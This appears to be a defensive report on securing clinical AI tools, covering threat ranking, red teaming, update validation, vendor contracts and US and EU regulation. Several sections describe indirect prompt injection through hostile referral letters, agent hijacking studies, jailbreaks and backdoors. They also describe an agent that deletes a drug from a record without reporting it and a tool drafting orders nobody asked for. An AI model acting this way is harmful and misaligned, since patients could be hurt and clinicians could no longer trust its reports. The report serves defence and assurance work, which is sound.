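Indirect injection comes first because almost anyone can send a letter and a missing drug is hard to notice. Its likelihood is only 3 because there are no recorded cases. Excessive agency here means the tool drafts orders nobody asked for or opens records it doesn't need. Its likelihood is 4 because it requires no attacker, but a cardiologist has some chance of spotting an unwanted order before signing it.

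Supplier compromise covers a break-in at either company, in which the intruder steals the clinic's letters or alters the software. Criminals have a long record of attacking suppliers, and a single break-in could affect every customer. Poisoning would be the hardest to detect, but it is low on the list because an attacker who publishes false text can't control which products learn from it or whether the effect survives later training. Privacy leakage means the tool reveals another patient's details, usually one patient at a time. Theft of the whole archive counts as supplier compromise.

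### Without the power to draft orders

Suppose the clinic turns off the ordering function and limits the tool to reading the current referral and summarizing it. In HSCC's template, this change would be a control, and the new scores would be the remaining risk.

| Threat | Score with draft orders | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 60 (first) | 48 (first) |
| Supplier compromise | 45 (third) | 36 (second) |
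| Poisoning | 25 (fourth) | 20 (third) |
| Privacy leakage | 18 (fifth) | 18 (fourth) |
| Excessive agency | 48 (second) | 6 (fifth) |

Excessive agency drops from second place to last because its likelihood falls from 4 to 1 and its harm from 4 to 2. The tool can still write a bad summary, but it can do little else without permission. For injection, supplier compromise and poisoning, harm falls only from 5 to 4. It falls because a false summary has to mislead the cardiologist before it affects the patient, while a false order needs only a signature. The missing blood thinner showed that a summary can mislead the cardiologist, so injection remains the clinic's main problem with this tool.

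The ranking depends on guesses about attackers. If the clinic rated the likelihood of injection at 1 because nobody has documented a case, the score with draft orders would fall from 60 to 20, and injection would drop from first place to fourth. Reasonable people could disagree about that rating. The case for turning off the ordering function depends less on these guesses, because doing so lowers four of the scores and raises none, whatever the clinic believes about likelihood. A person would then have to write the orders again, and some clinics will decide that the time saved by draft orders is worth the risk.

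This kind of score is also a poor way to compare a clinical model with everything else a hospital has to protect. Ransomware could score at most 25, even with a 5 for both likelihood and harm, because the ransom note makes it obvious and so earns it only a 1 for difficulty of detection. It would only tie with poisoning, which has no confirmed clinical case, although ransomware shuts hospitals. Multiplying the ratings is better suited to ranking hard-to-detect threats to a single tool. The record of actual attacks is a better guide to the hospital's overall budget, and it supports spending on tested backups, quick patches for internet-facing systems and enough paper forms to last well beyond four hours. Removing an unnecessary permission from an AI tool costs little by comparison, so it can be done right away.

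## What must assurance of clinical AI test that an IT security audit does not?

The clinic can check the summariser's permissions to confirm that it no longer drafts orders. That check can't show whether the summariser follows instructions in a hostile letter, because that depends on how the model responds to text. Assurance is the evidence and checks that justify confidence that a system is secure enough for its use. For a clinical model, it has to cover the model's answers as well as the computers around it.

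| | IT security audit | Assurance of a clinical model |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Data, accounts, networks and computers | All of these, plus the correctness of the model's answers and the privacy of its training data |
| What counts as failure | Someone reads, changes or blocks something without permission | The model gives a harmful answer, reveals patient data or takes a wrong action, even if every login was valid |
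| How testers check | Vulnerability scans, penetration tests, reviews of settings | Deliberate attacks on the model, and accuracy tests on local patients |
| What evidence it produces | A list of weaknesses and proof of repair | Failure rates, with the number and kind of attempts behind them |
| What a patch means | A repair that should leave the software's function unchanged | Sometimes a new model that gives different answers |
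| Who must judge the result | Security specialists | Security and machine-learning specialists, together with clinicians |
| When the result expires | At the next scheduled test or major system change | Also when the model, its instructions, the patients or the known attacks change |

### One tool, two kinds of test

An IT security audit of an image classifier checks who can log in to the image archive and whether the server has the latest patches. Both can be in order while an authorised dermatologist submits an altered photograph. Assurance must therefore also measure how often the classifier's answer changes when testers alter photographs. A penetration tester can prove that a vulnerability exists by breaking in once, and a second attempt after the repair shows whether it is gone. One wrong answer from a classifier proves little, because every classifier makes some mistakes. The useful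 result is a failure rate, together with how much the testers were allowed to change each image.

For the sepsis model, an IT security audit covers the data feed and the list of people who can change the alert threshold. It doesn't show whether the model works on this hospital's patients. A model that resists every attack could still miss sepsis in dialysis patients if the training data included few of them. The hospital also needs to measure the model's normal detection rate so that it can notice if tampering lowers it.

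Suppose a referral says a patient should stop a blood thinner five days before a procedure, but the language model's summary says the patient has already stopped it. A security specialist might accept that as a fair paraphrase, but a cardiologist would recognize that the patient may still be taking the drug and could bleed during the procedure.

Testers have to compare the patient's record before and after each task an agent performs, because the agent's replies may leave out some of the changes it made. For example, it might report that it booked a procedure without mentioning that it also deleted a drug from the record.

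Researchers often leave clinicians out of robustness testing. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that changed the input to a medical language model to see whether its answers held up. Only 19 reported involving experts, and only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in practice. The figure of 11 matters less for security, because the reviewers counted deliberate deception as implausible and an attacker can use it. The review also excluded tools that only summarise, so it provides no evidence on the clinic's summariser.

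Clinicians can find failures that a security scanner would not flag. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes an exercise in which 20.1 percent of ChatGPT's responses in medical contexts contained inappropriate content. About half of those contained hallucinations, or fluent but invented statements.

### What HSCC wants from a red team

In AI red teaming, testers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) recommends it for high-risk and critical-risk tools, separately from ordinary network penetration testing. Its guide lists seven targets, which the table applies to the example tools.

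| Target | What a red team would try to find out |
|---|---|
| Robustness to altered inputs | Does a slightly altered scan change the classifier's answer? |
| Prompt injection | Does hidden text in a referral change the summary? |
| Jailbreaking | Can a user get around the language model's safety rules? |
| Data extraction | Can a user make the model reproduce patient data? |
| Output manipulation | Can someone make the model recommend a dangerous drug? |
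| Model inversion | Do the sepsis model's answers reveal sensitive features of its training data? |
| Privilege escalation | Can the agent reach records outside its permitted scope? |

The list has no entry for backdoors. HSCC deals with poisoning mainly through checks on the training data, which is reasonable because a red team would have little chance of guessing an unknown trigger. But a good red-team report is therefore not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

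HSCC wants red teaming before a tool first goes live, after every material update and at least once a year. A hospital can use its own qualified staff, hire a specialist firm or require an independent report from the vendor. HSCC advises hospitals with few resources to rely on the vendor's report and add their own tests of prompt injection and of the connections to local systems.

Whether any of this happens depends on the risk tier, and HSCC's suggested scoring template could rank the clinic's summariser too low. The template rates patient safety, influence on decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and risk of bias from 0 to 3 each. A summariser might plausibly score 2, 2, 0, 2 and 1, a total of 7 out of 15. That makes it medium risk, and HSCC does not specifically recommend red teaming for that tier. None of the five ratings depends on whether strangers can send text to the tool. A hospital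 could correct for this by red teaming every language model that reads outside documents, whatever its score.

HSCC also wants hospitals to track findings until they are closed, as they do after a penetration test. Closing a finding is harder with a model. If a developer retrains a summariser on ten hostile letters whose instructions it followed, it may ignore the instructions in those ten but still follow an eleventh letter that makes the same request in other words. Testers should therefore write new letters and test the summariser with them before closing the finding.

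In HSCC's chart of responsibilities, the security chief is accountable for red teaming, while the chief medical officer or medical informatics chief is accountable for clinical validation. The chart lists clinical informatics staff among those the security chief should consult about red teaming, but no practising clinicians. A hospital that follows the chart closely could leave security staff to decide whether an AI recommendation was medically harmful.

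### When an update changes the answers

A security patch to ordinary software should fix a vulnerability without changing anything else, whereas retraining a model is meant to change its answers. HSCC warns that the effects of retraining on clinical behaviour may not be immediately apparent, and it wants hospitals to treat these updates as strictly as changes to clinical systems.

Suppose a sepsis tool sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 0.60. The vendor retrains it, and the new version scores every patient 0.05 higher. Any accuracy measure that depends only on how patients rank will be unchanged. But on a ward where ten patients a day used to score between 0.55 and 0.60, nurses will now get ten extra alerts a day. Neither version contains a coding error, and a vulnerability scan would give the same result for both.

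HSCC recommends that a hospital catch such changes by testing each material update on data that resembles its current patients, as well as on the original test set. Staff should compare the results with the old version's performance there and with the vendor's published figures. If any measure gets materially worse, the hospital should stop the rollout.

Small hospitals will struggle to do this well. If a model catches 85 percent of sepsis cases in the long run, a test on 100 septic patients could by chance show a rate between about 78 and 92 percent. Running both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually hard group of patients affects both.

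Shadow mode is attractive for the same reason. The new version runs on live data, but staff see only the old version's alerts. In a staged rollout, one ward starts using the update before the others. HSCC suggests either method where the risk justifies it.

The hospital also needs to be able to return to an earlier version of the system. HSCC recommends taking a snapshot before each update and writing down the criteria for restoring it. If the vendor has combined retraining with a security patch, restoring the old version also brings back the vulnerability that the patch fixed. Hospitals should therefore ask vendors to release the two separately where possible.

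HSCC counts a significant upgrade to the supporting software as a material update. Routine patches can sometimes affect a model too, so they also need a check, though a lighter one. Staff could run a fixed set of old scans through an image classifier after each patch and confirm that the answers are the same. A language model is harder to check this way because it may word the same summary differently each time.

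HSCC's short post-update checklist has four steps: confirm the version and what changed, check connections and access, compare test cases with the baseline, and confirm that monitoring works. It doesn't include repeating the attack tests, although the section on red teaming calls for that after material updates. Someone using only the checklist could approve an updated model that summarises better but follows instructions in hostile letters more often. HSCC's minimum controls for small hospitals don't include any update validation, even though small hospitals may receive the same vendor updates as large ones.

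### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose the clinic tests its summariser on 300 letters chosen at random from those it normally receives, and a cardiologist finds no dangerous errors. If the true rate of dangerous errors is p, and the results are independent of each other, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is

(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this bound. Thirty clean letters give a bound of about 10 percent, and 3,000 give about 0.1 percent.

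If the clinic receives 20,000 letters a year, a bound of 1 percent still allows for nearly 200 dangerous summaries. The bound is much higher for groups of patients with few letters in the test. If only 15 of the 300 letters concern people on blood thinners, the upper bound for them is about 18 percent.

The letters also have to be independent. If the testers write 30 letters and make ten slightly different copies of each, they get 300 results but not much more information than from 30 letters.

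Random testing doesn't cover an attacker, who chooses the wording of a letter deliberately. Suppose one wording in 1,000 makes the summariser leave out a drug. A random test of 300 wordings has a 74 percent chance of including none of them. But an attacker who finds one can send it every time, and the failure rate on that attacker's letters could be close to 100 percent. A larger random test wouldn't solve this, because the attacker needs only one wording that works and the number of possible wordings is practically unlimited.

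### Tests that adapt

A better test lets testers see what fails, change the attack and try again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared the two approaches on agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time in a simulated office. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings, including a bank.

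The model is too old for the 81 percent to be a guide to current products. The comparison is still useful because both tests used the same model and only the attackers' effort changed.

CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for a single attempt to 80 percent when an attack counted as successful if at least one of its 25 attempts worked. If every attack had a 57 percent chance each time, each would almost certainly have worked at least once, so the 80 percent figure implies that some attacks nearly always failed. The average therefore doesn't show which harms are likely. A buyer of a clinical agent should ask for separate results for different actions, such as sending a harmless message and deleting a drug.

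*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse once attackers could adapt to them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, although some models resisted far better than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common, so a hospital can't infer much from a product's resistance to attacks developed on a less resistant model.

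Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested language models on medical exam questions, and the median score was above 80 percent. AI agents then altered 100 questions that each model had answered correctly, for instance by adding distracting stories or physiologically impossible details. The agents had up to five rounds and adjusted their approach to the model's answers. On average, 94 percent of the correct answers became wrong. Even the most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69 percent of the questions.

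That doesn't mean the models would be wrong 94 percent of the time in a clinic, because a model with a 40 percent chance of failing in each round would fail at least once in five rounds 92 percent of the time. Some of the changes also made the exam question harder, which is different from attacking a tool. Chang and colleagues classed an earlier version of the study as clinically implausible and found no expert involvement, though the published version reports validation against board-certified clinicians. Pan and colleagues tested six of the models on more realistic, open-ended health questions, where the average failure rate was 76 percent. The study is good evidence that exam scores don't measure resistance to pressure, but it doesn't reliably show how often any product will fail.

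*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes most medical red teaming as fragmented, limited to single domains or based on small sets of prompts. A red-team report is stronger evidence if:

- the testers attacked the exact version and set-up that the hospital will use, including its defences;
- they could see the results and revise their attacks;
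- they tried the finished attacks on cases they had not used to develop them;
- they repeated each attack and reported each harmful outcome separately;
- the report states their skills, their access and the time they spent;
- they had no stake in a good result.

Even then, if the testers fail to break the tool, that shows only that they couldn't do it in the time they had. Where possible, a hospital should also have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's ingenuity. If the record system blocks the summariser's account from changing the medication list, no rewording of an attack will get around the block. Differential privacy offers a comparable guarantee about leaks from training data, within the limits its ε sets.

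### Can an AI agent do the audit?

Hospitals rarely have anyone who can write these attacks. In 2026, Eniolade tested whether AI agents could do part of the work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions outlining every step, but no working code. It had at most 40 commands to write and run four tests, combine the results into a score out of 100 and file a report.

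The tests covered evasion, membership inference, calibration and distance from the decision boundary. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 70 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 70 percent die. The boundary test measures how far a patient's data has to move towards that of a patient with the opposite result before the model changes its answer. Each test gives a value from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and the total is

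score = 100 × (0.35 × evasion + 0.25 × membership + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × boundary)

The agents audited six models. Three classified breast tumours, and three predicted deaths in intensive care from vital signs, age and sex. The table gives the reference results Eniolade used to mark the agents.

| Model | Evasion value | Total score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour: simple weighted sum | 0.004 | 56.84 | Not recommended |
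| Tumour: decision trees, calibrated | 0.521 | 71.21 | Conditional |
| Tumour: decision trees, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 90.41 | Fit for production |
| Intensive care: simple weighted sum | 0.767 | 55.60 | Not recommended |
| Intensive care: decision trees, calibrated | 0.324 | 59.60 | Not recommended |
| Intensive care: decision trees, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 77.71 | Conditional |

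Three AI models each audited all six clinical models three times, for 54 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got full marks on all 18 runs. GPT-4o, an older model, did so on 11. In five of its seven failures it stopped without filing a report, and in one it submitted an empty file. In the seventh it ran all four tests correctly but added up the results wrongly, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84. The experiment cost about $47, and Claude could audit all six models in roughly 25 minutes.

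These results show that the agents followed the procedure well, but not that the procedure finds the weaknesses that matter. Eniolade devised the scoring system in a companion paper that has not had independent peer review. The two perfect evasion values could mean that adversarial training worked, but the attack may have been too weak because the agents estimated its direction from a simpler substitute model. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

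A single score can also hide a serious weakness. The first tumour model had almost no resistance to evasion but still scored 56.84 because it did well on two of the other tests. Under the formula, a model with no resistance could reach 65, the minimum for a conditional verdict, by scoring perfectly on everything else. The marking was also lenient, because it accepted an agent's total if it was within 5 points of the reference. An agent could have reported 81 for the last model in the table and passed with the wrong verdict. In practice, the totals from Claude and GPT-4.1 were always close to the reference.

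The study covers only small models that work from tables of numbers. The hospital's sepsis model might suit a version of this audit, but an image classifier would need different settings and a language model would need different tests. The audit also leaves out poisoning and model extraction. For now, an agent could save a specialist time by running known tests, but someone still has to choose them and decide whether a good score is believable.

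### Checks from purchase to retirement

Even a good test is of little use if it is run at the wrong time. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, from October 2026, arranges the checks by stage and names who should do each. The table lists its main recommendations by stage, with a tool's first release as a separate stage.

| Stage | Check | Who does it |
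|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Trace the origin of the training data and the underlying model | Developers supply the records; hospital IT security verifies them |
| Before deployment | Test for known kinds of backdoor | Hospital IT security |
| Before deployment | Test clinical reasoning and the handling of unsafe requests | Clinical governance committee |
| During the first release | Limit the tool to a clearly defined job and assess how it could fail | Clinical governance and hospital IT security |
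| After deployment | Screen incoming text and filter outputs | Developers |
| After deployment | Approve high-impact actions | Clinicians |
| After deployment | Review logs and safety events, and repeat attack tests as new methods appear | Hospital IT security and clinical governance |

The early checks matter because some faults are easier to trace before a tool is in use. According to the review, if a backdoor first appears after deployment, staff could mistake it for a new attack. The review also describes how an attacker can edit a freely available model to plant false information without changing its benchmark scores. A signature added afterwards would not reveal the edit, so the hospital also needs the model's history.

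Two of the recommendations look optimistic. Few hospital IT departments could test a language model for backdoors, and many vendors would not give them enough access to try. The review also argues that a poisoned model's faulty logic is more likely to show up in complex clinical cases than in exam questions. This may be true of a model that has learned false medical facts, but not of one with a backdoor. The review calls its framework conceptual and says it needs testing in real health systems. The framework is a reasonable plan for dividing the work, but nobody has yet shown that hospitals that follow it suffer fewer attacks.

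### Is AI security mostly ordinary security?

Assurance of clinical AI partly overlaps with an IT security audit. Of the 16 items on the review's checklist, at least four would be normal in any hospital audit: user authentication with limits on requests, least privilege, audit logs with alerts, and incident response. CAISI also describes agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, as the latest version of an old problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

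The objection is right that ordinary security comes first. If an intruder replaces the model file, a red team's results for the old file no longer apply. HSCC recommends ordinary controls for AI systems with only small additions. It says logs should also record requests to the model and changes to its parameters, and the network should keep training, testing and live use apart. A hospital that already runs ordinary controls well therefore has less to add than an AI security vendor might suggest.

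But the old remedy for this problem is unavailable, because language models cannot reliably treat a letter purely as data. The table assumes that each control works perfectly.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Strangers who try to open records or replace the model | A letter from a referring practice; scans that an authorised technician mislabels; a user who tests whether someone was in the training data |
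| Logging | Misuse of accounts that would otherwise leave no trace | A hostile letter that produces a valid login and a normal request |
| Segmentation | An intruder who tries to move from a reception computer to the model | Scans and documents that the hospital sends to the model on purpose |
| Encryption | Anyone who tries to read or alter data on its way to the model | A scan or letter that someone altered before encryption |
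| Patching | Attacks through known coding flaws | Behaviour that the model learned in training |

Most of the entries in the last column involve people or documents the hospital has good reason to let in. Controls tight enough to stop some of them would require the clinic to refuse referrals. The clinic can instead write a few dozen hostile letters, give them to the summariser before it goes live, and ask a cardiologist to read the summaries.

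## Who has to supply the evidence: vendor, hospital or regulator?

The clinic could test how its summariser behaves by feeding it a few dozen hostile letters, but only the suppliers know what data the model was trained on and whether the company hosting it plans to replace it next month. How much they tell the clinic depends largely on their contract with it.

### One summariser, four organisations

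The hypothetical clinic's summariser starts as one company's general-purpose foundation model. An application vendor adds standing instructions and filters, perhaps fine-tunes the model, and sells the result. A third company supplies the electronic health record, which passes letters to the summariser and displays its output. The clinic chooses the templates and permissions.

| Organisation | What it can test | What it has to take on trust |
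|---|---|---|
| Foundation model provider | The training data, the parameters and the model's response to general attacks | How vendors and hospitals will use the model |
| Application vendor | The complete tool, on invented letters | The provider's training data; each hospital's settings |
| Record system company | The connection, the permissions and the logs | Whether the text that passes through is true |
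| Clinic | The complete tool, with its own letters and templates | How both companies trained the model; who their subcontractors are |

The provider can inspect the training data but can't rule out a backdoor. The application vendor is best placed to run most attack tests, because it has the whole tool and can spread the cost over all its customers. The clinic still has to repeat some of those tests on its own setup.

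The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) tells hospitals to ask about every link in this chain, including the vendor's own suppliers. It also warns that conventional code analysis misses many weaknesses in AI tools.

### What an AIBOM adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a program, including code from other companies. If the summariser's vendor had supplied one, the clinic could have checked it for Java when the flaw of November 2026 became public. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) covers the parts an SBOM leaves out. HSCC suggests that it list which features use AI, which are switched on, and which models and outside services they depend on. The summariser's AIBOM might list the foundation model and its version, the company that hosts it and the source of the fine-tuning data.

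An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is most useful when something goes wrong with a component the vendor got from someone else. If researchers find a backdoor in a freely available model, a hospital with good AIBOMs can look up which of its tools use that model. It can also check whether two products that seem to confirm each other's answers share a foundation model.

A hospital can't tell from an AIBOM whether the listed data has been poisoned, or whether the model will follow malicious instructions in a letter. An entry such as "public web text" is accurate but too vague to be much use. The vendor also writes the list, and may not know what the foundation model provider used. HSCC accepts "equivalent documentation" in place of an AIBOM, which is realistic, but a hospital with 30 vendors could end up with 30 documents in different formats that are hard to search.

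### How much evidence to ask for

HSCC ties its demands to four tiers of risk. The controls in the table build up, so a critical tool needs all of them.

| Tier | HSCC's examples | Added controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Word prediction, meeting schedulers | Names of AI components and third parties, security and privacy review, plans for human oversight and downtime |
| Medium | Decision support where the clinician decides | Plans for validation and monitoring, contract terms on updates and incidents |
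| High | Automated dosing recommendations, triage | Formal evaluation results, bias assessment, tested fallback, full vendor questionnaire |
| Critical | Diagnosis without physician review, AI-controlled ventilators | Clinical safety case, confirmed regulatory pathway, monitoring with alerts |

HSCC also wants hospitals to consider independent validation for critical tools, but doesn't require it. A vendor could therefore supply most of the evidence about its own ventilator software.

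The boundary between medium and high matters because formal evaluation results and the full questionnaire start at the high tier. A sepsis model could belong in either tier. A clinician makes the final decision, which suggests medium, but HSCC lists predictive models that influence treatment planning as an example of high. HSCC says to use the higher tier when in doubt.

The summariser is harder to classify. The medium tier assumes that people review all outputs and catch the errors. A cardiologist does read every summary, but she could easily miss an omission. A clinic that follows HSCC's definition should probably treat the tool as high risk, although the scoring template could put it in the medium tier.

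### What to put in the contract

HSCC supplies sample wording for 17 subjects. Some of it needs editing before a hospital uses it.

| Subject | HSCC's suggestion |
|---|---|
| Planned updates | 30 days' notice, release notes and a trial in a test environment |
| Security patches | 72 hours |
| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical, 24 hours otherwise |
| Loss of accuracy | Notice within 48 hours if performance falls by more than an agreed amount |
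| Patient data | No training on it without written consent |
| End of the product | At least 12 to 18 months' notice |

The guide uses the 72 hours both as the advance notice a vendor gives before a security patch and as the deadline for delivering an emergency patch. The clinic should choose the deadline. The Java flaw showed that a skilled team can prepare an attack within hours, so a vendor with a finished patch shouldn't hold it back for three days to satisfy a notice clause.

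HSCC's deadlines for reporting incidents vary too. The sample clause sets deadlines of 2 and 24 hours, but in the main text HSCC suggests 24 to 48 hours for security incidents, and two days for AI-related incidents under the contract that HIPAA requires with business associates. The sample clause is also unclear about whether the deadline runs from when an incident happens or when the vendor discovers it. If a hostile letter corrupts a summary in March and the vendor notices in June, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether the notice was late.

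Under the sample wording, the hospital can delay or reject an update and get help returning to the old version. This suits software on the hospital's own servers, but there may be no old version to keep if the vendor runs a single version for all customers or the foundation model provider retires the old model. HSCC acknowledges that vendors can't control whether a provider withdraws a model, and that a replacement cannot be assumed to perform as well without fresh validation. A vendor that promises 12 months' notice may have no similar promise from its own supplier, so the hospital should ask to see what the supplier has agreed to.

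HSCC advises hospitals not to let a contract inappropriately cap damages for harm to patients. But its sample liability clause lifts the cap only for data breaches, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law. If a summary leaves out a blood thinner and the patient bleeds, the cap would still apply unless the vendor had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately. A hospital that wants more protection has to add patient harm to the exceptions.

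Some of the proposed assurances are also weaker than they sound. HSCC's sample policy requires vendors to attest that their output "does not result in biased or discriminatory outcomes", which no vendor could honestly guarantee. For critical tools, a sample clause requires a yearly SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of the vendor's security controls. The report is useful, but it wouldn't show how the summariser handles a hostile letter. The more relevant clause requires vendors to provide the results of security tests, including tests of resistance to altered inputs. It doesn't specify the attacks, so a vendor could comply by running a few old ones. The hospital should name the attacks it cares about and require testers who can adapt them.

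### When several tools share one model

A hospital may buy its scribe, referral summariser and patient chatbot from three different companies that all use the same foundation model, so a fault in that model can make all three tools fail at once.

Suppose each of the three tools is unavailable on one day in 100. All three will be down together on about one day in a million if their failures are independent, but on one day in 100 if every failure comes from the shared model. In the second case, a hospital could not rely on one tool as the backup for another.

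Attacks can spread in the same way. A passage that works against the summariser is more likely to work against the chatbot if both use the same model, although their instructions and filters may differ. An update from the model's provider could change the answers of all three products at once, and each vendor might investigate its own product before anyone checked the shared model.

Sharing a model also has advantages. A large provider can afford more testing than a small vendor, and one repair can protect every product built on its model. Buying from companies that use different models reduces the shared risk but gives the hospital more suppliers to check. For most hospitals, the sensible first step is to find out which tools share a model and keep a way of working without any of them, such as filing referral letters where doctors can still find and read them.

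### What device law requires

A contract binds only a vendor that signs it, but FDA can demand evidence from medical device makers before a product goes on sale. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The maker must give FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after the sale, and must provide patches. FDA's guidance recommends that the application to sell the device also include a threat model and penetration test results.

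These duties were written with ordinary software in mind, and the section doesn't mention AI. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, evasion, data leakage, model inversion and model theft among the threats that makers should consider. Even final FDA guidance contains recommendations and doesn't create legal duties.

To cover future updates to a model, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. HSCC tells hospitals to require vendors to follow these plans where they exist. A hospital still has to check the new version on its own patients, because the plan covers the maker's tests, not the hospital's data.

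The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion) and attacks on confidentiality. Many AI medical devices would count as high-risk, but these duties do not yet apply to them. The article sets no threshold for compliance, so its effect will depend on the technical standards and on how strictly assessors interpret "appropriate". A US hospital could benefit if a vendor sells the same product in Europe and is willing to share the test results.

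### Tools outside device law

FDA's authority depends on what a tool is for, and some of the tools most exposed to hostile text fall outside it. HSCC describes ambient scribes, and the AI wearables and apps that patients use at home, as "non-FDA regulated". US law also excludes decision-support software from FDA's authority if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Many autonomous tools that analyse images, laboratory data or heart rhythms to diagnose patients or recommend treatment may count as devices and need FDA's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*.

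| Tool | Likely position under US device law |
|---|---|
| Image classifier | Usually a device |
| Sepsis model | Depends on its claims and on what the clinician can review |
| Language model for notes | Usually not a device if it only drafts or summarises |
| Agent | Depends on its task: booking appointments is administrative, but diagnosing is not |

The summariser probably never has to go through FDA review, even though indirect prompt injection came first in the clinic's threat model. The image classifier does, although an outsider who can only send in a scan would find it harder to attack than the summariser.

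Even when the FDA has authorised a tool, HSCC warns hospitals to keep their own risk rating separate from the tool's legal status, because approval doesn't mean that the risk to a particular hospital is under control. The American Medical Association has proposed a framework under which hospitals could bill for an algorithm's analysis without a doctor performing it. National Law Review explains that a tool could qualify for a billing code under this framework and still need FDA clearance.

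### The CMS roadmap

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the largest US public insurance programmes, and because it pays hospitals, it has more influence over them than most regulators do. On 13 November 2026 it published a roadmap for clinical AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* describes the roadmap as aspirational and non-binding.

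The security content of CMS's plans appears thin. National Law Review lists privacy and security vulnerabilities among the risks that CMS acknowledges, and ExecutiveGov (2026) mentions both cybersecurity and plans for secure data sharing. Neither account describes a security test that a vendor would have to pass. CMS also plans to work with FDA on monitoring products after they reach the market, which could produce useful evidence if it covers manipulation as well as ordinary errors.

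The roadmap's "better than today" standard, which compares AI with the care patients currently get, is reasonable for ordinary performance but could mislead about security. Suppose a summariser omits an important drug from 2 percent of letters, while hurried doctors miss one in 4 percent of letters. The summariser is better on average, but that average no longer describes the risk if an outsider can use text that would never fool a doctor to make it omit a drug from any letter they choose. A fair comparison would include letters from an attacker.

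Hospitals have asked the government for benchmarks and evaluation metrics. TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* reports that such requests were one of three main themes in the more than 7,300 comments HHS received on how to speed up the use of clinical AI. A shared set of attack tests would fit these requests well.

### The hospital's own committee

Somebody at the hospital has to read whatever evidence arrives. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests different arrangements by size.

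| Size | Who decides about AI |
|---|---|
| Under 200 beds | An existing committee, with a part-time AI coordinator |
| 200 to 500 beds | A standing subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members |
| Over 500 beds | A dedicated committee that reports to the board, with working groups for clinical, security, ethics and supplier reviews |

The subcommittee at a medium-sized hospital does the first review and escalates high-risk and critical-risk decisions. A small hospital may need a formal committee once it passes a threshold it sets itself. HSCC's example is five AI systems or a single high-risk one. By that example, a 25-bed hospital with one sepsis model could need a committee, which seems excessive.

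HSCC also wants vendors to supply validation evidence for each update before the hospital accepts it. The committee can therefore make it a rule to delay an update until the new test results arrive, unless it is an urgent security repair.

The governance playbooks that the Coalition for Health AI (2026) released in May cover similar topics. The playbooks, which had more than 150 contributors, set baseline controls in eight areas: policy, organisational structure, resources, AI lifecycle management, risk assessment, data, third parties and training. Cybersecurity isn't one of the eight, though it could come up under several of them. A hospital could use the playbooks to decide who approves a tool, and use HSCC's guides to decide what to ask about attacks.

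### What certification covers

CHAI designed the playbooks partly to help hospitals earn certification from the Joint Commission, the main US body that accredits hospitals. The Joint Commission (2026) launched its voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification on 1 June. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Hospitals can apply without the commission's ordinary accreditation.

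The certificate applies to the organisation and does not validate any AI product. It could show that a hospital has a process for approving a summariser, but it is not evidence that the summariser ignores hostile instructions. Patients and board members could easily mistake it for such evidence.

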